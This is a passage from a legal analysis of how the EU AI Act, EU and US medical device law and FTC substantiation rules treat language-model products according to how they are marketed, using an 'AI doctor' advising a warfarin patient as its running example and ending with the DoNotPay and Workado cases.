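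The comparison with hips is better in one respect, because each bag of blood was a separate product, while the "AI doctor" is one program that gives many answers. If any harmful error made a program defective, even one that prevents more injuries than it causes would be defective. An error rate is therefore a sensible place to start. But if only the rate mattered, the man's case would depend on which errors the court counted and what it compared them with.

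Suppose an "AI doctor" answers 100,000 drug questions, 1,000 of them from people on warfarin. It makes 50 dangerous errors in the warfarin group and 50 among everyone else, for an overall error rate of 0.1%. If doctors make such errors 0.2% of the time, the product looks twice as safe as a doctor. But its error rate for people on warfarin is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If doctors' rate for those patients is 1%, the product is five times as dangerous for them as a doctor.

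A seller that invites patients on blood thinners to rely on its product should have to meet the comparison for those patients. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can expect especially high safety from devices on which vulnerable patients depend. If a group of devices may share a defect, a court can treat each one as defective without proof that it has the fault. The man could similarly use the model's record with warfarin patients to show that the product was defective.

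Lambert worries that the Act lets companies argue that the public expects glitches in new technology, which would lower the standard. But that argument would be hard for a company to make if it advertised its product as a doctor, because the test is what people are entitled to expect. The advertised purpose also affects which error rate counts as normal. An "AI doctor" would be compared with doctors, and a product sold only to check drug interactions would be compared with ordinary interaction databases.

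## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a seller's claims about an "AI doctor" help determine which requirements the product must meet before it goes on sale, whereas courts usually examine such a product after it has harmed someone.

### Purpose and misuse

The Act calls a company that supplies an AI system under its own name the provider, and an organisation or professional that uses the system the deployer. Article 3(12), whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements", including "the specific context and conditions of use". If a company advertises its product as a doctor but describes it as a text generator in its technical file, the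 advertising therefore still counts towards the product's intended purpose.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that does not fit the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. The user does not have to do anything wrong. If a company sells a recipe assistant and the man on warfarin asks it about ibuprofen, his question is misuse in this sense, even though many people would do the same.

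In negligence and product liability, a company may be liable for any use it should have expected. Foreseeable misuse matters less under the AI Act. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must plan for it, but misuse alone does not make a system high-risk. The maker of a general assistant outside that category has no duty under these rules to plan for questions about drugs, however common they are.

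The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An "AI doctor" that tells a man on warfarin to take ibuprofen therefore performs poorly. The same answer from a recipe assistant could injure him just as badly, but it wouldn't count as poor performance under the Act's definition.

### How purpose makes a system high-risk

Most of the Act's detailed requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways under Article 6, and its intended purpose matters in both.

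Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the EU's laws on medical devices. That law must also require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list includes choosing between job applicants, assessing students and scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must record its reasons before selling the system and must register it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people or systems that are high-risk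 because of the product safety laws.

Under label C, an "AI doctor" that offers to diagnose the man's back pain is likely to be a medical device, and it will be high-risk if device law also requires an independent assessment. The clinicians' tool under label B could be high-risk in the same way, depending on whether device law covers a tool that finds and cites evidence. A general assistant under label A is not obviously high-risk, even if it runs on the same model. Its developer still has some duties, because the Act regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

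The provider's description can also matter when a model is one part of a larger product. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, and its maker adds a language model. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model added to catch dangerous drug combinations is therefore a safety component. A model that tidies up doctors' notes lacks that purpose, but the Act also counts any component whose failure would endanger health, and dropping the word "warfarin" from a patient's notes could do that.

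### Systems sold for almost any use

General assistants are hard to classify by purpose because their makers invite almost every use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed a way to classify them on 19 May 2026. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from misuse. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe unambiguously what a system does and what it is for.

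Under paragraph 12, the purpose of a system with many uses "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly when the system is capable of those uses and people can reasonably be expected to try them.

A provider cannot avoid this result with a sentence in its terms of service if its examples or overall presentation promote the use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. "Do not use this assistant to choose job applicants" would have little effect if the company's home page showed the assistant ranking CVs. In the EU, a company would face the same problem if it called its product "AI doctor" but said in small print that the product gives no medical advice. OpenAI's statement that its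 health space was not for diagnosis or treatment could count for more if its advertising and examples kept to the same limit.

Under paragraph 13, the provider classifies its own system, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the classification. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Freshfields, having a human check the output does not keep a system out of the high-risk category, because the check does not change what the system is for. The company behind the clinicians' tool therefore could not avoid that category just by stating that doctors remain responsible for their decisions.

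The draft partly supports the law firm DORDA's view that a chatbot's behaviour determines its purpose, since the system's capabilities matter when its marketing sets no limits. But providers could object that this stretches the definition in Article 3(12), which refers to the use that the provider specifies. A company that says nothing about recruitment has not specified it. The Act already calls foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose "misuse", and the draft's paragraph 12 could turn some of that misuse into purpose. The Commission could reply that a company which advertises "ask it anything" has said something about its purpose, and that "anything" includes recruitment.

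Providers could also object that almost every popular assistant would become high-risk, although the draft describes the category as "limited and proportionate". To avoid that classification, companies might repeat long lists of exclusions on every page, and users would probably ignore them. The consistency requirement would still help somewhat, because companies would have to remove examples that contradicted their exclusions.

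Paragraph 12 has limited effect in the warfarin case because Annex III has no general entry for medical advice. Answering health questions therefore makes a general assistant high-risk only if device law also covers the assistant. The same assistant could more easily qualify as high-risk under paragraph 12 because employers use it to rank job applicants.

Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines would not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should keep a record of its reasons (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It does not appear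 to have published that text by early December.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Under Article 8, a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. The provider's claims therefore affect what its duties require as well as whether they apply.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. For an "AI doctor", these include overlooking a patient's other medicines and answering when the user has left out a necessary fact. The provider must reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk is acceptable. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information.

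The Article is less clear about misuse. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but its clause on taking measures refers only to risks from intended use. Paragraph 5, however, refers to reducing all the risks evaluated under paragraph 2. It makes more sense to read the Article as requiring measures against misuse too, because there is little point in making a provider evaluate a danger it may ignore.

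Before the sale, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Suppose the company behind the "AI doctor" decides that fewer than one in 1,000 of its answers to people on blood thinners may be dangerous. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 test questions without a dangerous answer would be

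0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

A clean result on 3,000 questions would therefore give the company about 95% confidence that its model meets the threshold. The company must set the threshold first, so it cannot choose one to fit the results. But the Act does not specify the threshold, and a less careful company might choose one in 100, which it could support with a clean result on only 300 questions.

Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and what could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. A hospital that buys the clinicians' tool could then find out that the tool's error rate is far higher for patients on blood thinners than it is overall.

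Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override it. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Such oversight works reasonably well under label B, where a doctor can read the citation and reject the answer.

These duties are a poor fit for an "AI doctor" sold to the public. The instructions are for deployers, and someone who uses a system for personal reasons is not a deployer under the Act. So the man with the sore back may be the only person overseeing an answer he cannot judge, with no clear right to see the accuracy figures. Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight into the system, so the company could partly fill this gap by having a pharmacist review answers about blood thinners.

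Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a figure or mention the intended purpose. However, Article 8 makes the purpose relevant to all these requirements, and Article 9 makes it relevant to the tests. An "AI doctor" might therefore need a much lower error rate than a product that suggests questions to ask a doctor. The state of the art also counts, so an error rate acceptable for a system launched in 2028 could be too high for one launched in 2031.

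A single accuracy figure for every system would make little sense, because accuracy that is good enough for drafting letters could be dangerous for checking medicines. But without a figure, a regulator may find it hard to prove that a provider fell short. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which could help. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. A company that has advertised only an "AI doctor" would then also have to state its measured accuracy, which a hospital could check and might be able to enforce under its contract.

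### When another firm changes the purpose

Suppose a small firm takes a general assistant that is already on the market and sells it as an "AI doctor". Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Paragraph 14 of the Commission's draft restates this rule for distributors, deployers and other firms. A firm also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

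The firm does not have to change the software to become the provider. Since advertising is evidence of purpose, a new name and website could be enough, although they might not be enough under the product liability directive. If the firm buys access to a model and builds its own product around it, it is the provider from the start, and Article 25(1) is not needed to make it one.

A hospital could also become a provider by telling its doctors to check prescriptions with a general assistant, if that use makes the assistant high-risk. The outcome is less clear when one doctor does this on her own initiative, because she has used the assistant outside its intended purpose but may not have changed that purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

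When a firm takes over the provider's duties in this way, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendments specify that the original company must share technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. They also allow authorities to fine companies that do not cooperate.

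However, the original company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The small firm could then have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to carry them out. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a bare exclusion would not determine the intended purpose of the original company's system. It would be odd if the same exclusion were enough to excuse the company from helping, but the draft does not address this.

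Article 25(4) has a separate rule for companies whose models or tools become part of someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will give. This rule has no equivalent exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, and it applies to general-purpose models even if they are open source. But a developer that forbids medical use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support an "AI doctor", and another firm might use its model to build one without an agreement.

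These rules allocate regulatory duties, so they do not prevent an injured patient from suing the model's developer over a defective component.

### Medicine, law and science

Medical tools count as high-risk mainly through device law. Annex III adds a few health-related uses, including deciding which emergency patients to treat first, assessing whether people are eligible for public healthcare, and pricing health insurance. Freshfields also gives the example of a system that sorts patients by stage of disease based on how they walk, which is high-risk because it uses biometric data to categorise people. A medical product that has none of these uses and does not require an independent assessment under device law is not high-risk, no matter how boldly its seller advertises it.

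A legal tool's category depends on who uses it. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover tools for lawyers or their clients.

Suppose a company sells separate versions of a legal research model to judges and barristers, and both versions invent the same precedent. Under the Act, the judges' version is high-risk and the barristers' version is not, although a barrister who cites the precedent could mislead the judge. The difference is partly justified, because a judge's decision binds the people in the case, while the other side can challenge what a barrister says. But a tenant who asks an "AI lawyer" about a deadline may have nobody to check the answer. The seller owes her none of the high-risk duties, and if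 a wrong answer causes her to lose €20,000, she cannot recover it under the product liability directive either.

The way a seller describes a legal tool can still bring it into the category. Under the Commission's draft, a product for "everyone who works with the law" could count as a product for judges unless the seller consistently excludes them. But a simple search tool for judges might qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). As Freshfields reads the draft, indexing and searching can be preparatory work, but a system that recommends how to decide a case may influence the decision too much to qualify.

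A narrow scientific purpose can remove a product from the Act altogether. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Putting a system into service can include supplying it to a deployer for first use, so the exemption may cover some products that companies sell to laboratories. It does not cover a general-purpose model just because scientists use it. It also would not cover the tool under label B if the company called it a "research tool for clinicians", because doctors use the tool to treat patients.

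The exemption affects the high-risk duties less than it seems to, because Annex III does not list scientific research. A product sold as an "AI scientist" would generally not be high-risk even without the exemption, even if it invented experimental results. Advertising it as having a scientist's skill would therefore have little effect under the Act, although researchers might rely on it as heavily as patients rely on an "AI doctor".

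### New dates and the treatment of medical devices

The high-risk requirements are not yet in force. Those for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Commission missed its deadline to publish classification guidelines six months before that date. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay helped speed up the amendments, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Technical standards and national authorities were also late.

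Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation delayed the requirements for Annex III systems, such as tools for judges, until 2 December 2027. It also delayed the requirements for systems covered through product safety laws, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

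A high-risk system that goes on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. An "AI doctor" that goes on sale in June 2028 could therefore be exempt for a time. But AI companies often replace the model behind a product, which would probably count as a significant change. A general assistant that becomes an "AI doctor" in 2029 should not be exempt, because it was not a high-risk system before the date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

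The regulation kept medical devices under the high-risk rules and in the same part of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements will apply to them directly, alongside device law. It moved machinery to a different part of the annex, so most of the Act's requirements will apply to machines only through machinery law.

However, the regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a product safety law already gives equal or better protection. For medical devices, the Commission could in principle limit the duties on risk management, instructions, oversight and accuracy, as long as overall protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to limit Article 8, so the intended purpose will still affect what the remaining duties require. Until August 2028, the seller of an "AI doctor" in the EU has to comply with device law but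 not with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

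## Intended use in medical device law

In 1963, an American court held that ordinary honey was a drug because its seller had promoted it as a remedy for various diseases. American law treats medical devices the same way, defining them partly by whether the maker intends them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and EU law does much the same. Whether a language model is a medical device can therefore depend on how it is labeled.

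### What shows a maker's intent in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, defines intended use in regulation 21 CFR 801.4. According to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the term means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their advertising and other statements can show this intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances in which they sell it.

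Those circumstances can include the seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the seller has never advertised. Doctors often use devices in ways that the FDA has not reviewed, so the regulation protects manufacturers who merely know about such uses.

Zegarelli and Herling treat this protection as a general rule in *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*. They argue that the FDA could not regulate a chatbot as a device just because its maker knows people ask it for medical advice. The maker would have to promote or encourage that use. But the regulation's wording protects only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and only when health care providers use them. The general assistant under label A is not such a device, and the man with the sore back is not a health care provider. OpenAI's knowledge that hundreds of millions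 of people bring it health questions could therefore count as evidence of intent, though it might not be enough alone.

When the FDA last revised its regulation on intended use, some companies asked it to consider only promotional claims. It refused, and its explanation in the Federal Register (2021) describes cases in which courts considered other evidence. One shop sold synthetic marijuana as incense labelled "not for human consumption", though it knew customers consumed it. A manufacturer denied that its surgeons' gloves were for medical procedures, but its only customer bought them for nothing else. The FDA argued that under a claims-only test, sellers could escape regulation by leaving out a claim or adding a false disclaimer. The seller of an "AI doctor" therefore could not rely on a notice that the product gives no medical advice.

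The maker of a general assistant is in a better position than the incense seller, because most of its customers really do use the product for non-medical purposes. But a product's design can also be evidence of its intended use. The FDA gives the example of a stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open, whose size suits a different use from the one its maker describes. A developer that trains its general model on medical conversations has arguably designed it for medical use too.

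The developer can reply that it was making the model's answers to common questions less dangerous. Similarly, when a drug firm warns doctors about the risks of an unapproved use, the FDA does not treat the warning as evidence that the firm intends that use. The same approach makes sense for safety training, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to train their models on drug interactions.

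### Software for doctors and software for patients

In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. This is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart recordings.
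- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The clinicians' tool under label B could meet all four criteria. The FDA's examples of software that can fall outside the definition include a program in which a clinician enters several drug names and reads about known interactions. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer describe how it built and validated the software, and that the software point out missing information. A program that warns about interactions should also link to a trusted, current source. By contrast, the FDA would treat a program that ranks depression treatments as a device if doctors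 could not read the full studies behind the ranking.

The fourth criterion is hard to apply to language models because a model can attach a real citation to an answer it did not derive from that source. A doctor who reads the citation may therefore not be reviewing the actual basis for the answer. However, the criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A single wrong answer about ibuprofen would not turn the tool into a device, but a feature that interprets X-rays would.

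The FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that Congress had not. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

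Label C falls outside the exclusion, which covers only software for health professionals. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The "AI doctor" is therefore a device even if it cites the same sources as the clinicians' tool.

The FDA does not enforce its rules against every device. According to its *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, the agency concentrates on software that could endanger patients if it failed. An archived U.S. government list from 2022 includes programs that provide drug-interaction information among those the FDA did not plan to pursue. If that policy still applies, a company might be able to sell the public a simple interaction checker without FDA review. The policy would be harder to extend to an "AI doctor" that chooses a painkiller for someone.

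A seller might also present its product as a wellness app. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep and relaxation. A seller can claim that its app helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to disease is not a device. If the software connects a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, the FDA merely chooses not to enforce its device rules.

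An app could therefore encourage exercise as a way to live well with high blood pressure, but this policy would not cover advising a man on warfarin about painkillers. The FDA excludes products that give treatment guidance or claim to be clinically equivalent to an authorised device, though the passage that says so is mainly about wearable sensors. The agency looks at what the product does as well as how the seller advertises it, so renaming the "AI doctor" a "wellness coach" would not help much.

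### The European test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation relies more on the manufacturer's own words than US law does. Article 2(12) defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer specifies in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention the product's design or the manufacturer's knowledge of how people use it. Under one of the regulation's recitals, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in healthcare. A general assistant with no medical claims is therefore more clearly outside the rules in the EU than in the United States.

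Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, both under an earlier directive, show how the test works. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), BioSemi sold equipment that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and a competitor objected that it was not certified as a medical device. BioSemi replied that the equipment was not for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

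*Snitem* (2017) concerned Philips software that helped hospital doctors prescribe drugs. One function used a patient's data to detect dangerous drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that software with such a function is a medical device, even though it does not act directly on the body. If a program has both medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need certification.

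The clinicians' tool under label B can therefore be a device in the EU but not in the United States. Both definitions depend on what the maker intends, but Congress excluded software whose reasoning a professional can review, and the EU has no equivalent exclusion. A tool that only finds guidelines might avoid the EU rules, but one that the company offers for checking a patient's own medicines does the same job as the Philips software.

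Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Products in all three classes need an assessment by an independent body, and this requirement also makes them high-risk under the AI Act.

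In *AI Companions for Mental Health*, Gennari and Palmieri (2026) expect a chatbot sold as a mental health device to fall into class III if death cannot be ruled out. A bleeding ulcer can also be fatal, so the products under labels B and C could fall into class III too. A seller might object that this reading would put almost all prescribing software in the highest class, and that under label B a doctor can catch the error.

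Article 7 prohibits misleading names, text and pictures in the advertising of devices. For example, a company could not obtain certification for a program that explains medicine leaflets and then advertise it as an "AI doctor", because the name would suggest uses that nobody had assessed. But Article 7 applies only to devices, so a company that successfully argues that its chatbot is not a device also avoids this prohibition, though general advertising law still applies.

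Lawyers can disagree about the intended purpose of OpenAI's separate health space. Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer (2026), in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor*, argue that the space plainly meets the EU definition, and that OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment looks like an attempt to avoid the rules. OpenAI initially left the EU, Switzerland and the UK out of the launch. After *Brain Products*, however, a court would need evidence of a medical purpose in OpenAI's own material. The strongest evidence might be OpenAI's invitation to users to connect their medical records for more relevant answers.

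### The evidence a claim requires

The same model may therefore need clinical evidence before sale under one label and none under another.

| Label | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A: general assistant | None, unless the FDA infers a medical purpose from its design or use | None, if the maker claims no medical purpose |
| B: clinicians' tool | None, if it meets the four criteria | Clinical evaluation and independent assessment, if it is for checking a patient's own medicines |
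| C: "AI doctor" | Depends on the risk class and whether the FDA enforces the rules | Clinical evaluation and independent assessment |

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk device can usually get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. An "AI doctor" has no obvious predecessor, so its maker would probably have to show directly that it is safe and effective. In the EU, every device needs a clinical evaluation, and a class III device normally needs a clinical study as well.

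American companies now have less guidance on how to test medical software. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation on 7 January. The FDA's decision support guidance of 29 January still lists the withdrawn document as an existing policy.

A broader claim also requires more evidence. If a product gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions, its maker can be 95% confident that at most one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. That might be enough for a product that only checks whether painkillers interact with blood thinners. The maker of an "AI doctor" that answers 200 kinds of medical question would need 600,000 test questions, and experts to judge the answers, to have the same confidence about each kind.

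The company could instead spread 3,000 questions evenly over all 200 kinds, which leaves 15 about blood thinners. If 5% of the model's answers on that subject are dangerous, the chance that the test finds none of them is

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

The company would miss the problem almost half the time. A regulator should therefore ask for separate results on the most dangerous subjects, or require the company to narrow its claim.

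It is not clear whether any regulator had authorised a generative model for patients by December 2026. Gennari and Palmieri report that the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a language-model-based tool for surgical patients. This status gives a company more help from the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell the product. They also mention Woebot, a mental health chatbot that shut down in 2025, as one of the few products of its kind to undergo clinical validation.

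### Should the test be what the product does?

The intended-use test leaves a gap because a general chatbot can give the man on warfarin the same advice as a regulated device, while its maker avoids the device rules by claiming no medical purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested two general models, both now old. Both readily produced the kind of advice that the FDA regulates when it comes from a device, though the FDA had authorised neither model for that purpose.

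Gennari and Palmieri argue that regulators should also consider what a product does, how people can be expected to use it and what risks follow. They propose this functional test for AI companions, chatbots that form long-term emotional relationships with users. Makers often sell them for companionship or well-being, but some users treat them as therapists.

They list five signs that a companion needs health-related scrutiny: it gives tailored guidance about distress or mental illness; it holds conversations that resemble counselling; it adapts to the user over time; people can be expected to rely on it instead of, or alongside, professional care; and its users are likely to be vulnerable. No single sign is required, but a combination would create a presumption in favour of scrutiny and, where appropriate, of applying device law. The maker's stated purpose would still count but would no longer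 decide the matter alone.

The first two signs would need rewording for drug advice, but the others fit well. An assistant that reads a user's medication list tailors its answers to that user, and someone who cannot get an appointment may well use it instead of a doctor. A patient on a blood thinner is also especially vulnerable to a wrong answer.

American law already allows much of this test because the FDA can consider design and known use. In the EU, Gennari and Palmieri suggest that a national court could ask the Court of Justice to adopt their criteria. To do so, the Court of Justice would have to depart from *Brain Products* and look beyond the manufacturer's own material when applying Article 2(12). The change would therefore be legally easier in the United States, but the FDA has recently been reducing its oversight of medical software.

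Gennari and Palmieri accept that the current test gives companies legal certainty. A company can check its advertising before it launches a product, but it cannot predict everything that millions of users will ask. The findings of Weissman and colleagues also cause a problem for a purely functional test. If almost any capable model gives device-like advice on request, a model sold for translation or programming could also count as a medical device.

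Regulating every general tool this way would be expensive, and many developers would probably block health questions instead. Blocking them could harm people who have no other source of advice, since doing nothing was the riskiest option in Wu and colleagues' study.

The FDA heard a similar objection in 2021, when companies argued that treating design as evidence of intent would discourage innovation. It replied that design had long counted as such evidence without discouraging innovation. For example, a company can sell a device with an unreviewed software function locked and unlock it after getting clearance. That solution suits programs with separate functions. A developer cannot easily disable everything a language model has learned about ibuprofen, but it can prevent the model from reading users' medication lists.

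A functional test could also restrict access to information. In 2021, some critics told the FDA that using a company's truthful statements as evidence of intent raised free speech problems. The FDA answered that governments often use speech to prove intent, and cited a clinic operator who injected patients with liquid silicone to enlarge their buttocks. The operator's statements to patients helped prove the purpose, but the danger came from the silicone. This answer works less well for a chatbot, because its words are both the product and the source of the danger. Requiring approval before a program may discuss medicines would be uncomfortably close to requiring approval for a medical book.

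*Snitem* suggests a narrower functional test. Regulators could assess individual features, and treat a feature as a device if it uses a person's own health data to recommend what that person should do. General explanations of medicine would stay outside the rules. This would make it harder to avoid regulation by renaming a product, without classifying every general assistant as a medical device.

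The hardest cases would be ordinary typed questions. "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" is a request for general information, while "I take warfarin, so can I have ibuprofen?" is a request for personal advice, although the correct answer is the same. A regulator could avoid classifying each question by starting with features that the company designs for personal health data, such as access to medical records. Device law would then still not protect someone who only types a personal question into a general assistant.

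## Action against claims of professional ability

Device law applies only to medicine, but companies also sell AI products as lawyers and scientists. Two other kinds of law cover claims like these in many fields. Advertising law requires sellers to have evidence for their claims, and licensing law reserves certain professions for qualified people.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission set out the American rule on substantiation in a policy statement, FTC (1984), which it still applies. Advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies the seller has grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none.

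A seller that advertises its model as 99% accurate based on a guess has broken the law even if it later proves the figure, though the proof might persuade the FTC not to bring a case or to seek a narrower order. Puffery needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

If an advertisement cites evidence, for example by saying "tests prove" something, the seller must have at least the evidence it cites. If it cites none, the FTC decides how much the seller needs by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. A claim about drug interactions needs far more support than a claim that a model writes good birthday poems, because a false claim about drug interactions can put someone in hospital. But if the FTC demanded a clinical trial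 for every health claim, it would also keep some true and useful claims from the public.

Under label A, the general assistant, the company claims nothing about drugs, so it needs no evidence about them. Under label B, the company can support "cites its sources" fairly easily by checking a sample of citations. The name "AI doctor" under label C is harder to support because it implies an ability that the company has not spelled out. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for reasonable interpretations of their advertisements as well as for their explicit claims. One reasonable interpretation is that the product checks medicines about as well as a doctor does, and the company would need tests comparing the product with doctors to support it.

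### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the company also advertised an "AI lawyer" that could write "ironclad" demand letters, draft contracts and challenge speeding tickets. The FTC announced a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024.

The complaint alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the results, as the FTC explained when it finalised the case. Techdirt quotes further allegations that the service combined chatbot software with a connection to ChatGPT, and that none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. DoNotPay's website also quoted the Los Angeles Times as finding the robot "astonishingly similar" to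 a human lawyer, but the quotation came from a high school student's opinion piece on a site for user-generated content, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The lack of testing was enough for the FTC to charge that the claim had no support. The agency did not have to find a customer who had lost a case or count the service's mistakes.

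DoNotPay agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service as a professional would, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The company must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. The order normally lasts 20 years.

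The order also covers professional services outside law, including medicine, pharmacy and scientific research, so DoNotPay could not relaunch its chatbot as an "AI doctor" without evidence that it performs like one. However, the order sets no minimum accuracy for the chatbot's answers. DoNotPay can comply by testing its product against professionals, or by dropping the comparison and leaving the product unchanged.

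### Two figures that regulators did not believe

Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, although customers used the product on marketing material. In tests on non-academic text from AI programs, it was right about 53% of the time.

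An FTC official compared the product to a coin toss when the agency announced the settlement. The model may have been good at the task its developers trained it for, but the FTC objected that it could not reach 98% "for its intended purpose", the work customers bought it to do. The same reasoning would apply to a company that tested a model on medical exam questions and then advertised the score to patients, who often leave out facts that exam questions include.

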